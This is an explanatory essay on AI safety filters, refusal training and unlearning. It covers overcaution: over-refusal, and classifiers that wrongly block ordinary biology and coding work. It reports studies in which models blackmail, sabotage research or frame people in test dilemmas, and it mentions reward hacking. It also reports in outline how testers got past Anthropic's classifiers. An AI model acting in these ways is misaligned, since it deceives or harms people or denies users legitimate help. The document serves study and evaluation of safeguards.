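Even a very low false alarm rate can produce more wrong flags than right ones if harmful conversations are rare. Suppose a service handles 10 million conversations and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest produces

- 1,000 × 0.95 = 950 right flags
- 9,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 wrong flags

Only about 9% of the flags are right, although the filter classifies 99.9% of all conversations correctly. In general, if h is the share of harmful conversations, c the share of those that the filter catches and f the false alarm rate, then

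share of flags that are right = c × h / (c × h + f × (1 − h))

For half of the flags to be right in this example, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, less than a tenth of what it was.

The final system in the table would flag 5,000 of the 10 million conversations. Even if it caught all 1,000 harmful ones, 80% of its flags would be wrong. If only 1 conversation in 100,000 were harmful, at least 98% of its flags would be wrong. Nobody outside the companies knows the true share of harmful conversations, which surely varies with the subject and with how attractive the model is to attackers.

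A first check that takes little compute helps because it raises the share of harmful conversations among those that reach the second stage. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, or 550,000 conversations in the example. If these include all the harmful ones, 1 in 550 is harmful. However, the remaining harmless conversations are harder to tell from harmful ones because the probe flagged them too.

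An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets blocked. False alarms mostly affect people with a legitimate interest in subjects close to the blocked ones. Sharma and colleagues found that wrong refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. If a service wrongly blocked 0.05% of requests, and all of those came from the 1% of users who work in a sensitive field, those users would have 5% of their requests wrongly blocked.

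### Handing the request to a weaker model

Until recently, a filter that blocked an answer usually replaced it with an error message or a stock refusal. Anthropic's newer models can instead pass the request to a less capable model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two versions of the same network. Mythos 5 has some safeguards removed and is available only to selected partners. Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers that cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its outputs, and work on building other leading language models. When a classifier flags a request in the ordinary apps, the app sends the request to the most recent Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at launch, and tells the user. Developers who call Fable 5 from their own programs get a refusal by default, with a category that explains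 it, but they can choose to have flagged requests sent to Opus instead.

This makes false alarms less serious, because the user gets a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. It also makes the classifier's task easier, because the classifier only has to find the requests on which the stronger model might make a dangerous difference, rather than separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

On ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws in browser software into working attacks, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but after an average of 27 turns, so Fable 5 had usually done some work before they stopped it. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 on such tasks, because the classifiers reliably trigger on them. That holds only for people who aren't trying to avoid the classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body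 that tests AI models, got the protected model to answer single questions about attacking software within a few hours. About two days later, its testers could sometimes get the model through several steps of a longer attack, though not reliably through a complete one. The institute described these as interim results from a short test.

Three days after the release, the US government restricted exports of both models, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could do the same and that the method had only reached the filter's "safety margin".

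The safety margin is a set of requests that the classifiers block even though Anthropic expects most of them to be harmless. It addresses the objection that filters make errors near their boundaries. If the requests near the boundary are harmless, someone who gets slightly past it obtains nothing dangerous. But people whose ordinary work falls within the margin lose access to the best model, and Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than before. The company acknowledged that many users had complained about overly broad safeguards.

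Before restoring access in July 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method from the Amazon report over 99% of the time. Anthropic considered this leak minor, but the classifier that closed it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Developers can monitor some requests instead of blocking them. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into those it allows, those it monitors and those it blocks. Monitoring does less than blocking to prevent harm, but it doesn't stop legitimate users from getting answers.

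The number of jailbreaks doesn't show how badly a filter fails, because some jailbreaks let through only borderline material and others let through almost everything. Anthropic notes that the industry has no agreed scale for a jailbreak's severity. Its draft scale scores a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how much skill it takes to use and how easily people can find it. A common scale would be useful, but a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own filters has an interest in low scores.

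### Blocking almost all of biology

Anthropic went further in biology and launched Fable 5 with almost every biology question blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this as the alternative to delaying the whole model by weeks or months. Biology shows entanglement in the text itself, because the same work can serve medicine and weapons. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on the toxic parts of snake venom.

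In an informal experiment by seconds0, Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. With so few questions, the difference between high-school biology and virology may be due to chance, but the blocking of high-school biology clearly isn't.

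In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this reduced fallbacks on biology questions by about 85%. If all the eliminated fallbacks were for requests that the new rules permit, about 85% of the earlier fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's current standards. The company says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but gives no figure for how much it misses. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. It plans to give vetted researchers separate access, which would use information about the person that a classifier can't get from the text.

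The next model, Fable 5.1, again has a wide margin in cybersecurity. Anthropic says its safeguards cause fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but still trigger more often than Opus 5's. False alarms can also cost users money, because under the billing rules in September 2026, Anthropic charged for requests that its biology classifiers blocked before any answer appeared. Anthropic said that charging for these requests discourages coordinated attacks, and that biology was among the categories with the fewest false alarms.

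A hidden filter is worse than a visible one for users it wrongly catches, because they may rely on a deliberately poor answer and have no reason to complain or ask again. Fable 5 launched with a hidden filter aimed at people suspected of building competing models. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* reports that the filter made answers worse without telling the user. After protests, Anthropic replaced it with a visible switch to Opus 4.8, which it expected to cause more false alarms.

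### When the forbidden set is a name

In late 2024, users of OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT noticed that it couldn't write the name "David Mayer". Cuthbertson (2024) reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* that the program showed an error message and ended the conversation. Willison (2024) lists five other names that had the same effect, including those of the law professors Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain and the Australian mayor Brian Hood.

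The fault affected only the ChatGPT apps. Programmers who used OpenAI's models directly could still get the names, so the cause was almost certainly a filter around the model. 404 Media found that a chat ended if a listed name appeared anywhere in a prompt. It also ended if the prompt gave the name spelled backwards and asked ChatGPT to reverse it, which suggests that the filter checked the output too.

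Willison notes that many of the people on the list had complained that ChatGPT defamed them. The model had made up stories about Hood, for instance. If OpenAI's aim was to prevent defamation, it replaced a ban on false and damaging statements about a person, which is hard to check, with a ban on the person's name, which is trivial to check. The name ban stops the defamation, but it also blocks every true statement about the person and about anyone who shares the name.

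Kowatek's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, a copy of an article by the journalist Benj Edwards, describes some consequences of ChatGPT's filter on certain names. A teacher with a student called David Mayer couldn't get help sorting a class list. A website owner could deliberately trigger the filter by adding one of the names to a page, which would stop ChatGPT from reading it.

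OpenAI soon made "David Mayer" work again. Several other names remained blocked, and Texas Standard reported that the company hadn't explained why.

### Filters outside English

The error rates above come from tests that were mostly in English or didn't separate languages. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers in ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and isiZulu. A language model wrote two harmless and two harmful prompts for each of several hundred realistic situations, each set in a particular country. Native speakers labelled the prompts and checked the translations. Because the harmless and harmful prompts concern the same situation, a filter can't do well just by reacting to a sensitive topic.

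The filters were scored with F1, which falls with both missed harm and false alarms. About half of the prompts were harmful, so random guessing would score about 50%. Nearly half of the specialised guard models scored 53.1% or less in the African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard, two widely used filters, erred mostly by missing harmful prompts, while the others erred mostly by flagging harmless ones. In real traffic, where harmful prompts are much rarer than in this test, almost all the prompts those other filters flagged would be harmless.

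A larger filter isn't necessarily better. The 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma beat the 27-billion-parameter version. A general-purpose model further trained on African languages scored 90.6%, and Azime and colleagues trained a classifier with only 270 million parameters that was competitive with much larger ones. The weakness therefore seems to come largely from missing training data. But the small classifier's training prompts were produced in much the same way as the test prompts, so it may do less well on what people really write.

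Measuring safe behaviour is also harder in these languages. If a model responds to a harmful request with garbled text, a test that only checks for harmful instructions counts the response as safe. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance". To distinguish it from deliberate refusal, they had a judge model score each answer separately on how it handled the risk, how well it fitted the culture and how good its language was.

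Llama 3.1 8B, a small general-purpose model, scored 76.0 out of 100 for handling risk and 74.1 for language in English. In the African languages, its scores fell to 32.2 and 8.4. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, scored 96.7 and 86.2 in the African languages. Another GPT-5.6 model did the scoring and may have rated Luna too highly because the two are closely related, although people checked a sample of its verdicts.

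A model that fails to help with a crime only because it writes poor Wolof may start helping once its Wolof improves. Azime and colleagues further trained two small models on answers to harmless prompts and proper refusals of harmful ones. Both models then gave fewer incoherent answers and deliberately refused more often.

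## Is it better to train against bad outputs or towards good ones?

Unlike a filter, refusal training changes the model itself. In Anthropic's tests, refusal training alone stopped far fewer attacks than the classifiers did, but developers still rely on it because it shapes every answer, including those no classifier checks. It can make bad answers less likely, good answers more likely, or both, and critics of subtraction say that only making good answers more likely works.

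### Lowering the probability of a bad answer

Developers usually begin by training a model to imitate good answers, some of which are refusals. They then collect comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. If the prompt is a harmful request, the answer picked should be a refusal.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a second network learns to predict these choices and gives each answer a score, the reward. The language model then learns to earn high rewards while staying close to its starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the goal as maximising

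average reward − β × KL(π‖p)

where p is the starting model, π is the model in training, and β sets how strongly the KL divergence holds π back. The best possible π is

π(y) = p(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the reward is 0 for every permitted answer and −c for every forbidden one, permitted answers keep their relative odds, and the solution approaches ideal subtraction as c grows. If forbidden answers start with 95% of the probability, a penalty of 5β leaves them with 11%, and 10β leaves them with 0.09%. In theory, preference training can therefore come arbitrarily close to subtraction, though real rewards also favour some permitted answers over others.

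DPO, the method that damaged the story-writing models in *Antislop*, aims at the same solution without a separate reward network. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, it minimises

L = −ln σ( β [ ln(π(y⁺)/p(y⁺)) − ln(π(y⁻)/p(y⁻)) ] )

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The first logarithm measures how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. The loss falls as the first grows relative to the second. Each training step pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected one's down, and pushes harder when the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Because both pushes change the same network, the preferred answer can still lose probability.

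The DPO loss depends only on how much training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so very different outcomes can have the same loss. Suppose both answers start at 10%. Training might raise the preferred answer to 20% and lower the rejected one to 5%, or it might lower them to 1% and 0.25%. In both cases the preferred answer ends up four times as likely as the rejected one, but in the second, almost 19% of the probability has moved to answers that don't appear in the loss. Guarantees that DPO reaches the right solution assume, for instance, that the comparisons cover the possible answers well, but a typical dataset has two answers per prompt.

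### Where the probability goes

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) asked three small models to agree or disagree with a statement in one word, and trained each with DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", some of the probability gain went to "No" and "Never".

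A simplified case shows how this can happen. A network scores each possible next word by multiplying its hidden representation by a vector for that word. A DPO step moves the representation in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose the vectors have a single coordinate, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −1.5. If "No" is preferred and "Never" is rejected, the difference is 0.5, so the representation moves towards "Yes". After a step of that size, the score of "Yes" rises by 0.5, that of "No" falls by 0.5 and that of "Never" falls by 0.75. The loss is lower because the score of "No" has risen relative to that of "Never", but it has fallen relative to that of "Yes".

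The same effect can make refusal training lower a model's refusal rate. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, marked refusals as preferable, and trained the model on the pairs. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so much of the training made one refusal less likely in favour of a nearly identical one. When they kept only the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most, by a measure based on hidden representations, refusal rates rose. They don't claim that the failure is universal, and they note that developers have often used DPO successfully.

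*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a related "squeezing effect". When training makes one output less likely, most of the freed probability goes to whichever output was already the most likely, and the effect is stronger if the rejected output was unlikely to begin with. Ideal subtraction would instead raise the probability of every permitted output by the same factor. Squeezing may look like success on a prompt where the most likely output is a sensible refusal, but if that output is a bad one that the comparisons left out, squeezing makes it even more likely.

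Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured these shifts in Pythia-410M, a very small model. Ordinary DPO lowered the log-probability of rejected answers by 26.4, but also that of preferred answers by 11.9 and of unrelated answers by 27.6. The log-probability of the most likely outputs rose by 5.9. With natural logarithms, a fall of 11.9 makes an answer about 150,000 times less likely. The paper's method pushes down less on a rejected answer once it is already improbable. With this change, preferred answers gained slightly and unrelated ones lost between 1.4 and 3.9. An earlier variant of DPO, which holds the scores near a fixed target, also kept preferred answers from falling. Much of the damage in these tests therefore came from pushing rejected answers down too far, and developers can limit it while still training against those answers.

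### What changes inside the model

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of units called neurons. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the hidden representation, multiplied by how active the neuron is. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for the vectors in GPT-2 medium that promote insults and obscenities. They trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the model's hidden representations, then picked the 128 neuron vectors closest in direction to the probe's vector.

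Lee and colleagues then used DPO on 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the 128 vectors hardly changed. Small adjustments throughout the network had shifted the hidden representation so that it activated the toxic neurons less. DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it, and they found the ability easy to restore.

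This account was right about suppression but too simple about the mechanism. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In each model before DPO, they changed only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting them to their post-DPO activity. This reproduced 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. After training, slightly more than half pushed less towards toxicity and the others pushed more, which left a net reduction.

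Neurons whose vectors point away from toxicity also contributed by becoming more active. When Yang and colleagues copied over the new activity of every neuron that pushed less towards toxicity after DPO, the toxicity score fell further than under DPO in two models and not quite as far in the other two. DPO therefore strengthened something opposed to toxicity as well as weakening toxicity itself. The suppression is also harder to check because no small set of neurons accounts for most of it.

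### Safety in the first few words

The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so training can make an answer much less likely by changing only the probabilities of its first few tokens. If it cuts the probability of a compliant opening from 90% to 0.01%, every answer with that opening becomes 9,000 times less likely, even if no later probability changes.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training relies heavily on teaching a model to open with a refusal. On a set of 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started that version's answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1% without any safety training.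 The model had already learned from ordinary writing that an apology like this usually leads to a refusal.

They also compared the two versions' predictions at each token of harmful answers. The predictions differed a lot for the first few tokens and much less after that. Part of the reason is that people who write example refusals don't start them with half a harmful answer, and a model that already opens with a refusal rarely produces the bad beginnings that a reward could penalise. This weakness doesn't show in a model's typical answers, but Qi and colleagues trace several known ways around refusal training to it.

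Later work supports the diagnosis. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to a training signal that weakens at later token positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that both imitation training and DPO mainly change the early tokens.

Other training methods can affect later parts of an answer, however. Qi and colleagues trained on examples that begin with harmful text and then turn into a refusal, which often made models more robust. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains in stages and measures how strongly a model suppresses the tokens of unsafe answers. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, its average suppression across three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before they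 answer, reports changes that persist throughout answers to safety-related prompts but stay small on general ones. A large change in probabilities doesn't prove that a model behaves safely, but models trained with the curriculum method also resisted attacks better.

A model can also have a deeper representation of harm than its answers reveal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the hidden representations at the markers that open an assistant's turn separate harmful answers from harmless ones, even when those markers are inserted partway through an answer. Part of the weakness would then be that the model recognises harm without stopping. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence that training is shallow comes from selected models and settings. Researchers have located components involved in refusal in some models, but this doesn't show that safety as a whole is a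 filter attached at the end.

### Who loses when a model learns to refuse

Traditional refusal training teaches a model to judge whether a request is acceptable, which is a poor substitute for judging the answer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same details about setting off pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that began "Tell me how".

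A yes-or-no decision also has no good option when a question has both harmless and harmful uses. Suppose 1,000 people ask the same question about a virus and one of them means harm. Refusing turns away 999 people with a legitimate interest, while a full answer helps the one who means harm. Training that puts more weight on refusing makes the model refuse more of these questions, which is how over-refusal arises.

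A test for over-refusal needs harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, because questions about cooking or grammar won't reveal it. Yuan and colleagues included some in a set of 620 prompts about biological risks. They graded safety separately from helpfulness, and scored the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 for a bare refusal to 4 for a full answer. A model that refuses everything would therefore have a perfect safety record but the lowest possible helpfulness score, so a test of safety alone would miss the over-refusal.

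Preference training can also make answers more alike. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the KL term in RLHF is partly meant to preserve variety and keep the model from settling on a single high-reward answer. Squeezing reduces variety. DPO also narrowed the vocabulary of the story-writing model in *Antislop*, but the list of bans there was unusually long, so the result doesn't tell us how much variety is lost in ordinary preference training. The loss matters more for some prompts than others. A model can refuse to help with a bomb in the same way every time, but users who ask for a short story would like different stories.

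Other losses fall on particular groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) found that methods meant to make models less toxic also made them worse at continuing text that was in African-American English or mentioned minority groups, in both automatic and human evaluations. The cause was misleading correlations in the data that defined toxicity. If comments that mention a minority are labeled "toxic" more often than others, a method can lower the model's toxicity score by steering it away from the mention as well as the abuse, which makes the model worse for people the method was meant to protect.

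These experiments are old and used much weaker models than today's. But the mechanism needs only a biased set of examples, so a newer training method wouldn't remove it without better data.

### Can a model learn only towards something?

Training can push a model away from bad outputs. The DPO loss contains a term that lowers the probability of rejected answers, and toxicity does fall in models trained with it. *The Geometry of Alignment* concluded that developers can only orient a model towards behaviour they want, which is false if taken literally. It is more defensible to say that when a loss specifies only what to avoid, the model's existing structure determines which other answers become more likely. Probabilities add up to 1, so any probability that training takes from one answer has to go to others.

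Training only towards good outputs has the opposite gap, because it doesn't single out the bad ones. Suppose imitation raises the probability of a good answer from 10% to 50% and shrinks all other answers, harmless or forbidden, by the same proportion. A forbidden answer that started at 9% still has a probability of 5%.

Combining the two approaches helps. When Razin and colleagues added an imitation term to the loss, so that training also directly raised the probability of the preferred refusal, refusal rates no longer fell. Choosing training pairs with clearly different answers worked even better. Both changes still train against bad answers, but they shift probability towards better ones.

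### As helpful as the policy allows

OpenAI made a larger change of this kind for GPT-5 in August 2025. Yuan and colleagues call the method safe completion. Imitation training first teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous details, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning then gives each answer the reward

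h × s

where h scores helpfulness from 0 to 1, and s scores compliance with the policy from 0 to 1. An answer counts as helpful if it does what the user asked or offers a good alternative.

Suppose complete instructions for a weapon score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for compliance, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 0.6 and 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. A training signal based only on whether the model refused would give both refusals the same reward.

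Multiplying the scores doesn't rule out all violations, however. If an answer that slightly breaks the policy scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.7 for compliance, its reward is 0.7, which is higher than the 0.6 for the fully compliant answer. Only severe or definite violations are certain to earn zero reward. The method therefore allows some minor violations near the policy's boundary to get more useful answers, unless s drops steeply there.

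Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts but only slightly for harmless ones. The large gain partly reflects the setup, because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and the training rewards alternatives to it. The safe-completion model did slightly worse on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing.

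Yuan and colleagues also had outside reviewers compare answers to 2,000 prompts, without showing them OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Training | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched models | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Matched models | Safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe completions | 90% | 56% |

The comparison between matched models is better evidence than the one between GPT-5 and o3, which differ in many other ways. OpenAI had also narrowed its policy on wrongdoing from prohibiting anything resembling instructions to prohibiting only answers that would materially help someone do harm.

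The newer models' failures tended to be less severe. On the biology prompts, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. In the matched comparison on the same prompts, safe completion was as safe as refusal training and about half a point more helpful. These results come from OpenAI's own study, but they give fairly good support for specifying the desired answer as well as the forbidden one. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move from bare refusals to explanations and safer alternatives.

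### Teaching reasons

Anthropic has tried to give its models a fuller account of good behaviour. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the company was moving from a simple list of principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response, to explaining why the model should act in certain ways. The explanation is in a 20,000-word constitution for Claude, which is separate from the lists of topics behind Anthropic's classifiers. Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss the constitution's basis in character and practical judgment rather than rigid rules.

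In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasons make a difference. They used fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent could advance its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of cases. They then trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI always behaved well, and the rate fell only to 15%.

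Next they created new examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with roughly three times as much data (85 million tokens). Only 3 million tokens of quite different conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, produced an equally large improvement. The model trained on advice also behaved better in a broader set of tests. The quality of the explanations was crucial, because the rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution.

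All of these datasets showed the AI behaving well, and none of the comparisons tested a penalty for behaving badly, so they can't establish that training towards good outputs works better than training against bad ones. The experiment shows that examples of abstaining from something only loosely specify good behaviour, since many different characters would abstain. Examples that include reasons rule out more of those characters.

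Training on situations like those in a test can also hide a problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas like those in a blackmail test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from the training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, a difference the blackmail test did not show.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. Their best mixture lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning. They expect larger collections to work better, but they don't yet know which features of the stories matter.

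### Positive targets have edges too

Developers still have to turn a constitution into training data and rewards, and Kutasov and colleagues found that this can go wrong even when the aim is clear. Selecting examples with the reward network that Anthropic was using at the time gave worse results than simply checking that the AI hadn't misbehaved. The network was bad at identifying good behaviour in such dilemmas.

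Examples also can't cover every situation. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all of its safety data was ordinary chats, without the tools that agents use. This had been enough for models used mostly for chat. Kutasov and colleagues think that in unfamiliar agentic dilemmas, the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude.

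Positive training therefore offers less protection than a whitelist, because a model can still produce outputs that its training examples left out, and their probabilities come largely from the original model. Adding tool definitions and more varied instructions to the training made models improve faster in the dilemmas, even though the requests didn't call for the tools. Broader training examples can cover more situations, but nobody can list every situation an agent will meet.

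Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for this kind of misbehaviour, but Kutasov and colleagues don't regard that score as a guarantee that it will behave well in other situations. They also don't expect their methods to prevent reward hacking. If a later stage of training rewards a model for cheating on its tasks, stories about honest AIs may not stop it from learning to cheat, so the developer also has to fix the reward.

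## Can knowledge be removed from a model without harming what lies near it?

Refusal training discourages a model from using certain abilities but mostly leaves them in place. Unlearning tries to take them out.

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, aim, like Ren and colleagues, for a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on the unwanted data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal in terms of abilities. Its ideal model, called the oracle, is trained on the same data after a perfect filter has removed everything directly about the unwanted ability. Both definitions protect neighbouring knowledge, because the ideal model is still trained on everything else.

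Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, apply a stricter test to the weights themselves. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it had dated from 1949, a model that had truly unlearned the year should have ended up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. They write the condition as

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where θ stands for the original weights, U for the unlearning procedure, Y for the answer, and I for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. The condition makes sense only for facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

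### Raising the loss and scrambling the topic

A language model learns by lowering its loss, which for each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, reverses this for the unwanted material. It minimises

L = −L(forget) + L(retain)

Gradient difference raises the loss on a forget set, which contains examples of the unwanted material, and keeps the loss low on a retain set, which contains material the model should still handle well. Without the retain set, the method is gradient ascent, which Ren and colleagues found mostly suppresses knowledge.

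The forget term works poorly both when a token is likely and when it is rare. Its push on the token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability under the model, so the push is very weak at 99% and almost at full strength once the token has become rare. And because −ln p has no upper limit, training never reaches a point where the material counts as forgotten.

Raising the loss on text to be forgotten also penalizes words that have little to do with the unwanted knowledge. Eldan and Russinovich give the example of Harry Potter saying "My name is Harry". Raising the loss on "Harry" does little to make the model forget the books, but it damages the model's understanding of "my name is". If the text says that Harry's best friends are Ron and Hermione, making "Ron" less likely makes "Hermione" the most likely answer, which is the same displacement as before, now caused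 by a change to the weights.

A variant called MaxEnt trains the model to give every token the same probability on the forget set. Training then has a fixed target, rather than a loss to raise without limit.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the hidden representations instead of the outputs. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, write its objective as the sum of two squared distances:

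L = Σ(forget) ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α Σ(retain) ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the model's hidden representation at token t, h₀(t) is the original model's representation at that token, u is a random direction chosen in advance, c sets how far to push in that direction, and α sets the weight on retention. RMU drives every representation on the forget set towards the same meaningless point, which leaves the later layers without useful information. It holds representations of other text where they were. The model therefore has to learn from examples which texts' representations to scramble, and any mistake damages neighbouring knowledge.

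### The model that forgot Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich wanted to train a model away from the Harry Potter books while giving it alternative predictions. For each token in the books, they asked what a model that had never been trained on them would have predicted.

They estimated this in two ways. They trained a copy of Llama-2-7B further on the books until it saw Harry Potter everywhere, then compared the two models' token scores:

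v(generic) = v(original) − α × max(0, v(copy) − v(original))

The method lowered the scores of tokens that the extra training had promoted and left the other scores unchanged. GPT-4 also listed about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the Harry Potter books, with generic replacements such as "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts and "Skyball" for Quidditch. The original model's predictions on the text with these replacements became the training targets for the unaltered text.

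The training took about one hour of graphics processor time, compared with 184,000 hours for the original model. When asked to name Harry Potter's two best friends, the new model answered with a talking cat and a dragon. The probability that "magic" would be the next word after "Harry Potter studies" fell from 22% to zero. Scores on seven standard tests changed little, falling by at most 2.3 points. Eldan and Russinovich concluded that they had effectively erased the model's ability to recall the books, but warned that the method might not work as well for non-fiction.

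In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested the same model in other ways. In the original evaluation, a judge rated how familiar the model's continuations seemed with Harry Potter, and the model scored 77% below Llama-2. But a model can lower that score just by avoiding the books' vocabulary, which is what the method trains it to do. On short trivia questions, the unlearned model did slightly better than Llama-2. On questions with two possible answers, the gap between the models was small. A probe could recover the correct answers to easy questions equally well from both models' hidden representations.

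The model had also lost knowledge that nobody meant to remove. Lynch and colleagues found that it had become noticeably less familiar with English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024) reports that it sometimes denied that J.K. Rowling had written the series, or that the series existed. Eldan and Russinovich wanted the model to behave like one retrained without the novels. Such a model would still have been trained on reviews and encyclopedias and could name the novels' author, so denying that the books exist is a bigger error by that standard than remembering a character such as Ron.

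### Forgotten facts that come back

A model that fails trivia questions may still have the knowledge they test, so Deeb and Roger designed a test for hidden knowledge. They collected independent facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century, and made Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't help anyone guess the year of another, so if the model could then recall the remaining facts, they must still have been in its weights after unlearning.

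The unlearned facts did come back after retraining. Deeb and Roger tried GradDiff, RMU and training on wrong answers, at settings that reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%. On every set of facts that the model had learned in its original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of what the original model reached after the same retraining. Even when they made RMU so strong that accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep fell to 25%, most of the unlearned years were still recoverable.

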